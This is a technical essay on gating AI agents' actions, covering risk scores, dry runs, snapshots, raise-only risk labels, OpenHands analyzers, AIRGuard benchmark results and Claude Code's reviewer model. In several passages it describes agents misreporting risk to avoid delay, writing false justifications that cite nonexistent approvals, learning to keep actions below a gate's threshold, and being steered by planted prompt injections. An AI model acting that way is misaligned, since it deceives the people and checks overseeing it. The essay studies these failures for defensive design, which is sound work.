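One policy limits data leaks. If an action sends anything outside the organisation, its score is the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read so far, divided by the top of the scale. Any other action scores 0. For example, if sensitivity runs from 0 to 4 and the customer list has level 3, an external email scores 0 before the agent reads the list and 3/4 = 0.75 afterwards, even if the text is identical.

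This rule would help distinguish messages whose tool and arguments look the same, but it would also give some harmless messages high scores. The highest level never falls during a task, so even a lunch invitation to an outsider scores 0.75 once the agent has read the list. An operator could start a new task with an empty history for unrelated work, provided the agent carries over no notes from the old one.

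The gate combines the scores of all its policies into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

With two policies that score 0.3 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Ten policies that each score 0.1 give 0.65, enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend running new policies without enforcement first. The formula gives a true probability only if the policies' violations are independent. If two policies react to the same customer list, the formula counts it twice.

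The gate can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval, instead of rereading the whole path before every action. The operator could add a running total of payments to catch a large payment split into smaller ones.

Such a summary can omit which action a human approved. In one of the example policies, a high-risk agent may not take an external action unless a human approval appears somewhere in its path. As written, an approval for a lunch invitation would satisfy the rule for a later email containing the customer list. CAVA's leases avoid this because each approval applies to one fingerprint. A gate could combine the two designs, using the ledger to decide when to request approval and the fingerprint to limit what that approval permits.

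The ledger also depends on labels that somebody wrote. If the database's owner registered the customer list as level 0, reading it changes nothing and the later email scores 0. The agent's registered purpose and risk class have the same weakness. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash of the agent's definition at registration and comparing it with the running version. This check would reveal a new tool or prompt, but not a registration that was false from the start.

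Their paper contains no experiments, and they call calibration the central open problem. A score of 0.75 should mean that about three quarters of such emails violate the policy, but nobody has the labelled records to check this. In a commercial implementation by Kyvvu, a company affiliated with two of the researchers, the scores indicate only severity. Its ledger may also lag slightly when many agents work at once, so it could miss a breach in which two agents act at almost the same time.

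The design also assumes that agents don't plan around the gate. Kaptein and colleagues call this assumption fragile, because an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to keep every step below the threshold. The operator can make that harder by hiding the scores, though an agent can still learn by seeing which actions the gate blocks.

### Observing an effect before it becomes final

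For some actions, the gate can measure the effect with a dry run instead of predicting it from records. In a dry run, a program lists the changes it would make without making them. Terraform, the program that deleted two websites and a database in the Amazon case, can produce such a list, called a plan. A gate that read the plan would have found several deletions behind the single "destroy" command.

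A dry run's output can also be incomplete. Terraform's plan lists the resources that Terraform manages, but it may omit other things the cloud provider deletes along with them, such as automatic database snapshots. The target can also change between the dry run and the real run, so the gate should execute the saved plan it examined instead of letting the agent issue the command again.

In many databases, the gate can measure a change more directly by running it inside a transaction, a group of operations that take effect only when the program commits them. Suppose an agent tries to delete 40 test orders but writes the condition too broadly. The gate runs the deletion in a transaction and gets the number of deleted rows from the database. If that number is 48,212 and the operator's limit is 100, the gate cancels the transaction and the orders remain.

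The row count comes from the database after it has run the real command, so it doesn't depend on how the gate parses the command. An open transaction can block other users from changing the same rows, so the gate can't hold it open while a person reviews the deletion. Instead, the gate can cancel the transaction, show the person the count and run the deletion again after approval, with the same limit in place. The count doesn't show whether the agent picked the right 40 rows.

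Staged writes separate preparing a change from putting it into effect. A coding agent can put its edits on a separate branch, and an email agent can hold messages in an outbox for ten minutes before sending them. Reviewers can then check the finished result, which is often easier to judge than the command that produced it. Staging helps only if a person or program examines the result before it takes effect.

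The gate can also stage the deletion of a disk that looks unused by detaching it and keeping it for a week. If a forgotten program still needs the disk, the program will fail, and engineers can reattach the disk with its data intact. This suits a disk with no known user, but detaching "vol-0417" would shut down the shop immediately, so the gate should still require a person's approval first.

### How a snapshot changes reversibility

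The gate can lower the risk of a deletion by first taking a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk or database at one moment. Suppose an unattached disk called "vol-0609" belongs to "sandbox" and contains data from an earlier project. It has no backup, so the function that rates deletions returns HIGH. The gate takes a snapshot, confirms that it is complete, and runs the function again. The function now returns LOW because "copy_elsewhere" is true.

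Keeping a snapshot can cost less than asking a person. At an assumed storage price of $0.05 per gigabyte a month, keeping a snapshot of a 500-gigabyte disk for a month costs $25. The operator would probably pay that readily for a valuable archive. For thousands of scratch disks, the rule that lets agents delete disks they created would be cheaper.

The snapshot has to meet several conditions before the gate can count it as a copy:

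- It must be outside the target, unlike the backups on "vol-0417".
- The agent must not be able to delete it, which means that a different account should own it.
- It must last long enough for someone to notice the mistake.
- Somebody must have tested that the operator can restore a working system from that kind of snapshot.

A snapshot of the production volume would save the data but not make the deletion low-risk. The shop couldn't take orders until the database was restored, which can take hours for a large one, and any orders placed between the snapshot and the deletion would be lost. The gate should therefore change its "irreversible" rating for the stored data but keep the overall level at HIGH.

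Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside the system it copied, such as an email in a recipient's mailbox or a file that someone has already downloaded. Restoring an accounts database doesn't return a payment, and may erase the record of it. For these actions, the gate has to decide before they run, or hold the effect in an outbox or a payment queue.

Sometimes a snapshot also defeats the purpose of the action. If a customer has asked a company to erase personal data, a snapshot taken before the deletion to guard against mistakes would preserve the data and prevent the company from complying. The operator would need a separate rule for such deletions.

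### Facts that no record holds

The gate can establish that "vol-0417" serves the shop, but it can't look up whether the user wants the shop gone. The company may be closing it, and the records for a planned deletion can be identical to those for a mistaken one.

A change ticket can supply part of the missing information. If the shop's manager has approved a ticket naming "vol-0417" and the agent can't edit tickets, the gate can treat the approval as a verified attribute. This works for planned changes that are described precisely. If a ticket only asks for "old storage" to be cleaned up, the agent has to decide which disks are old, and that is how the volume got on its list.

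Low-risk results have the same limitation. Forty deleted rows may be within the operator's limit and have a backup, but they can still be the wrong rows, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the backup has expired. Wang makes a similar point about CAVA's receipts, which prove what somebody authorised but not that the decision was wise. The agent's account of its purpose may be the only clue that it has misunderstood the task. If it says it is deleting "vol-0417" because the test project has ended, a person who knows the shop would recognise the error, but the gate has no record to check the explanation against.

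## Combining declared labels with independent checks

A gate that discards everything the agent writes about its own actions will lose some useful warnings. A gate can use those warnings safely if a declared label can make it stricter but never more lenient.

### The raise-only rule

If the levels run from low through medium to high, the raise-only rule is:

final level = max(declared level, derived level)

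| Situation | Declared | Derived | Final | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a scratch disk it created an hour ago | low | low | low | Runs |
| The agent deletes "vol-0417" | low | high | high | Waits for a person |
| The agent deletes 40 orders but doubts they are the right ones | high | low | high | Waits for a person |
| The cloud provider doesn't answer the gate's lookup | low | unknown | Depends on how "unknown" ranks | Depends on the rank |

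The final risk level is never below the level the gate derives from the records, so a caller cannot override that result by declaring a lower level, and the false "low" on "vol-0417" has no effect.

The formula can't be applied to the last row until the operator ranks "unknown". If "unknown" counts as high, the gate holds the action. If the gate ignores it, the gate relies only on the declared label whenever a lookup fails, as the five-line gate does.

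The rule also fails when both labels are low but the action is dangerous. Suppose the agent is unsure it chose the right 40 orders to delete but writes "low" to avoid a delay. The label from the records is also "low", so the deletion runs. The agent can still avoid a delay by not reporting a danger that is missing from the records, even though it gains nothing by contradicting them.

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 40 were dangerous, and the agent labelled 1,000 "high", including 20 of the dangerous ones. Suppose the derived check marks 500 actions high, including 30 of the dangerous ones, so it misses ten. If the agent's errors are unrelated to the check's, the agent will have labelled about five of those ten "high", and reviewing every action that either one marks high would miss only about five. People would have to review up to 1,000 more actions to catch the additional five.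 The benefit shrinks if the agent and the check tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

A caller that labels everything "high" would send all 10,000 actions to the reviewers. The formula can't correct this because it never lowers a level. Reviewers will eventually approve actions without reading them, and dangerous actions will run with a person's approval on record.

An operator can limit the damage by sending actions with a high derived level straight to a person, and first sending those that are high only because the caller declared them so to a cheaper check, such as a reviewer model. A quota on declared "high" labels can also help, but actions above the quota have to wait, because otherwise a caller could use up the quota to get further actions past the gate.

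### Pattern rules in OpenHands

OpenHands lets developers add checks that don't depend on the agent's own security_risk field. Its *Security & Action Confirmation* describes two rule-based analyzers, which run locally without calling a model or using the network.

PatternSecurityAnalyzer searches for known signs of danger. It looks for dangerous commands only in the text that will run, but it looks for prompt injection in everything, including the agent's written reasoning. So if an agent lists a folder while noting in its reasoning that it should avoid "rm -rf", the analyzer won't flag the note as a deletion.

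PolicyRailSecurityAnalyzer checks for dangerous combinations, such as a download passed directly to a program that executes it. Both parts must appear in the same field of the call. A download and an execution may each be routine, so matching either one alone would cause many false alarms.

A third component, EnsembleSecurityAnalyzer, takes the highest concrete level (LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH) that the other analyzers return. If the pattern analyzer returns HIGH and the agent's own label is LOW, the result is HIGH. OpenHands' developers chose the maximum over an average because the analyzers read the same input, so their results aren't independent. An average would also let a false LOW dilute a correct HIGH.

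A LOW from a pattern rule means only that no pattern matched. If no pattern covers the cloud provider's delete command, the rules will rate deleting the disk "vol-0417" as LOW, because they check only the text of the call and don't look up which server uses the disk. The final level will then be LOW unless the agent declares a higher one.

According to OpenHands' documentation, the rules also don't fully interpret shell commands, and they miss unfamiliar threats, some disguised text and anything beyond a length limit. Direct tool calls from a developer's program bypass both the analyzers and the confirmation policy. The analyzers only rate actions and can't forbid them outright, so OpenHands also recommends running the agent in an isolated environment.

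### How an "unknown" gets lost

The ensemble can raise a risk label but not lower it, as long as every analyzer returns a concrete level (LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH). According to OpenHands' guide, it ignores any UNKNOWN by default if another analyzer returns a concrete level. If all of them return UNKNOWN, the result stays UNKNOWN and the confirmation policy requires a person's approval. Developers can set propagate_unknown to true so that a single UNKNOWN is enough to require confirmation.

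| Agent's own label | Other analyzer | Default | With propagate_unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | UNKNOWN | Runs | Asks |
| UNKNOWN | LOW | Runs | Asks |
| UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | Asks | Asks |
| HIGH | UNKNOWN | Asks | Asks |

The first row can occur when the ensemble includes the agent's label and an analyzer that sometimes returns UNKNOWN. OpenHands supplies a placeholder analyzer that always does. A more realistic case is a custom analyzer that queries the cloud provider to find which server uses a disk and returns UNKNOWN when it gets no response. The agent's LOW would then decide the outcome, even though the developer added the query so that the gate wouldn't have to rely on the agent.

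In the second row, adding a check makes the gate more lenient. OpenHands' example of a custom analyzer returns LOW for any action that matches none of its patterns. Suppose the agent labels an unfamiliar command UNKNOWN. The command would normally wait for a person to approve it, but with the custom analyzer added, the ensemble discards the UNKNOWN, keeps the LOW and lets the command run.

With this default, users presumably see fewer prompts, because an action doesn't trigger one just because one of several analyzers can't rate it. That is reasonable for an analyzer that covers only a few kinds of action. For a check the gate depends on, such as the disk lookup, a developer should set propagate_unknown or have the analyzer return HIGH when the lookup fails.

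### Low risk is not permission

A combined risk level still doesn't show whether anyone authorised the action. An agent asked to summarise a report might email the report to an address it found there, and every check might rate the email as low-risk. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that assesses permission separately from risk.

AIRGuard first translates a tool call into a standard form that lists the action's type, target and expected effect, and the document or other resource that prompted it. It then compares this form with a record of the agent's authority, which lists who granted the authority, which actions and targets it covers, and when it expires. Only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can grant authority, so web pages and tool outputs can only provide information. Later steps can narrow the authority but not widen it.

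For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk as low, ambiguous or high. It then chooses a response:

d = E(Covered(a, α, ρ), q, H)

Here *a* is the proposed action in standard form, α is the agent's authority, and ρ records how far to trust the target and the resource that prompted the action. Covered is true if the authority and trust records allow the action, *q* is the estimated risk, and *H* is the session's history. The response *d*, from least to most strict, is to allow the action, to ask the user or run it in a sandbox, or to block it. A higher *q* can make the response stricter, but a low *q* can't make an uncovered action allowed.

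A planted note might lead the risk estimator to classify the disk "vol-0417" as disposable, but deleting it would still not be covered because it is outside the user's "sandbox" project.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on two benchmarks. AgentTrap has 50 harmless tasks and 91 attacks that use add-on skills and helper files. DTAP-150 has 50 harmless and 100 malicious tasks that use MCP tools in areas such as finance and law.

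| Benchmark and agent model | Successful attacks, without → with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without → with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% |
| AgentTrap, Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% |
| DTAP-150, Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
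| DTAP-150, Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

The loss of useful work on DTAP-150 is large, at 11 to 18 percentage points. Two other defences, ARGUS and MELON, lost more, completing between 42% and 60% of the harmless tasks. On AgentTrap with GPT-5.4-mini, both let through more attacks than got through with no defence, so small differences in these results may be due to chance.

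In a test of self-reporting, GPT-5.4-mini was given AIRGuard's policy in its instructions and asked to report its own decisions, with no outside check to enforce them. The success rate of attacks on DTAP-150 fell from 22% to 17%, compared with 4% under the full system. The written policy alone therefore gave little protection, though the model still completed 86% of harmless tasks, the same as without it.

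AIRGuard's strictness explains some of its success. In two of the published AgentTrap cases, the harmful helper script never ran because the agent had no authority to run programs, a limit that would also have stopped a useful script. Of the 17 attacks that got through with the two GPT models, 11 succeeded because AIRGuard didn't recognise the decisive action as risky. AIRGuard also can't check effects hidden inside a tool server.

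### The reviewer model in Claude Code

Deciding whether a vague request covers a particular action often requires understanding language, which fixed rules do poorly. Some developers therefore use a second model, called a reviewer model, to judge the agent's proposed action. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code uses such a reviewer in place of most requests for the user's approval.

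Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company built the feature. Users were approving 93% of permission prompts, and many had stopped paying close attention to them. The alternatives were a sandbox, which takes work to configure, and a setting that turned off the prompts and left no protection.

In auto mode, read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. The reviewer first does a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the reviewer rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding.

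The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds two things:

- **The agent's own messages**, because the agent could write a persuasive but false reason, such as a claim that the user had already approved the action.
- **The results of tools**, such as web pages and file contents, because attackers can plant instructions there. A separate check scans these results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

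The developers also tested giving the reviewer more or less information. When it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding tool results makes some actions harder for the reviewer to assess. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tries to cancel job "abc123". The reviewer can't check whether the agent found that identifier in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

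### A justification is also a label

Anthropic's first exclusion matters for any gate with a reviewer model. Suppose the reviewer reads the request to delete "vol-0417" together with the agent's note that it is a leftover test disk and the user has approved the cleanup. Without access to the provider's records, the reviewer has no other information about the disk, so its verdict will largely repeat the agent's claim. The log will contain a "low" rating from a separate model, but that rating still relies on a declared label.

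In some ways a written justification is worse than a risk field. A label of "LOW" gives the reviewer no reason to believe it, but in a written justification the agent can cite an approval that never happened and answer objections in advance. The most convincing justification may come from an agent that is honest but mistaken.

A reviewer is most independent when it gets its facts from a source other than the agent and gains nothing if the task finishes sooner. Using a different model isn't enough by itself, because two models that read the same false account can reach the same wrong verdict. Giving the reviewer a separate task can help even if the model is the same, as it did for Tang and colleagues' verifier.

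The replay test for risk fields also works for justifications. If a more confident justification turns refusals into approvals, the agent can influence its own review.

Justifications can still be useful under a raise-only rule. The reviewer first decides without reading the justification, then reads it in a second pass that can only make the verdict stricter. If the agent writes that it is deleting the disk because the test project has ended, but the session shows that the project is still running, the second pass can stop the deletion. This requires another model call for each action that passed the first review.

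Withholding the agent's messages removes only part of its influence. The agent still writes the commands, file names and arguments that the reviewer reads.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic measured the reviewer on three sets of actions. A false positive is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous action that it allows.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
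|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most false alarms but also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. A false alarm does limited harm, because the agent learns that the reviewer blocked the action and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

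Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. That is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also includes only actions that employees refused or that checks flagged later, and there may be others that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses the developers examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but accepted an approval that didn't cover the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Most of AIRGuard's remaining failures came from not recognising the risk. A gate could combine the two approaches by having a reviewer model judge the danger and using a fixed record to determine what the user has authorised.

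### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on one of its plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode (Anthropic, *Permission modes*). The default reviewer has changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. If Sonnet 5 isn't available, Claude Code may use the session's own model, so the same model can both propose an action and review it.

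The rules for approvals are now narrower. To clear a block, a user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, and the agent can't lift a restriction the user has stated by deciding for itself that a condition has been met. These rules address the main cause of the earlier misses, but Anthropic's newer error rates come from different tests and don't show whether the 17% miss rate has fallen.

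The reviewer also receives facts that the agent didn't write. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether any exists and gives the reviewer the result. It also checks whether code is going to a public or private repository. By default, it trusts only the project folder and the remote repositories configured when the session started, so the agent can't make a destination trusted by adding it during the session.

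These additions seem to help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found artificial attacks that got past the reviewer. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the environment, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

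In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, because even with no permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, whose reviewer reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

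Some declared information still reaches Claude Code's reviewer. It reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, so the operator needs to control who can edit that file. Operators can also give the reviewer a list of trusted repositories, storage areas and domains, which reduces unnecessary blocks. If an operator lists a public domain as internal by mistake, the reviewer may let the agent send data there. If the reviewer returns no verdict, however, Claude Code blocks the action.

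### Prompts that people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Anthropic reported in its August 2026 post that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, which suggests that they examine a proposal more closely when it covers a whole task. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

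Anthropic also tested whether people read permission prompts carefully. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

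The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. The commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task, which may have made them easier for a reviewer model than the 52 real cases. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had an interest in the outcome. Even so, the artificial setting alone can't easily explain the decline within sessions, because it was the same throughout.

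Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the sessions were graded by a model.

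Because of fatigue, each additional prompt makes users less attentive to the others. Yao and colleagues found that the pessimistic default for MCP annotations would more than double the prompts for harmless tools in their sample. That could make users less likely to notice a prompt for a dangerous tool. An overcautious caller can cause the same problem in a raise-only gate, because its unnecessary "high" labels draw users' attention away from the derived "high" labels.

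### What each check can contribute

| Check | What it can know | What the caller can influence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that read the call | The command and its arguments, for dangers that someone foresaw | How it words the call | Almost nothing per action, plus upkeep |
| Rules that read other records | Connections, backups, ownership and earlier actions | Facts that it can change before it asks | Lookups, and prompts when one fails |
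| Reviewer model | Whether an action fits the user's request, and any facts the software supplies | The wording of the call, and any explanation the reviewer reads | A model call and a delay |
| Human approval | The purpose of the work and plans that nobody wrote down | The content of the request, and how many requests there are | Attention, which declines with use |

One check can catch some of what another misses, but adding a check doesn't always help much. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Sending every command to both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have required a prompt for every action.

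A person who knows the system could add far more than those testers did. The shop's manager, for example, would recognise "vol-0417" if the request named the shop. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The operator can make that review more useful by sending the manager few requests and taking the facts in each one from the gate's records instead of the agent's summary. A manager who sees only "delete leftover test disk" is likely to approve it, but would have a reason to refuse if the request read "delete the disk used by shop-db-1, which has 212 open connections and no other backup".
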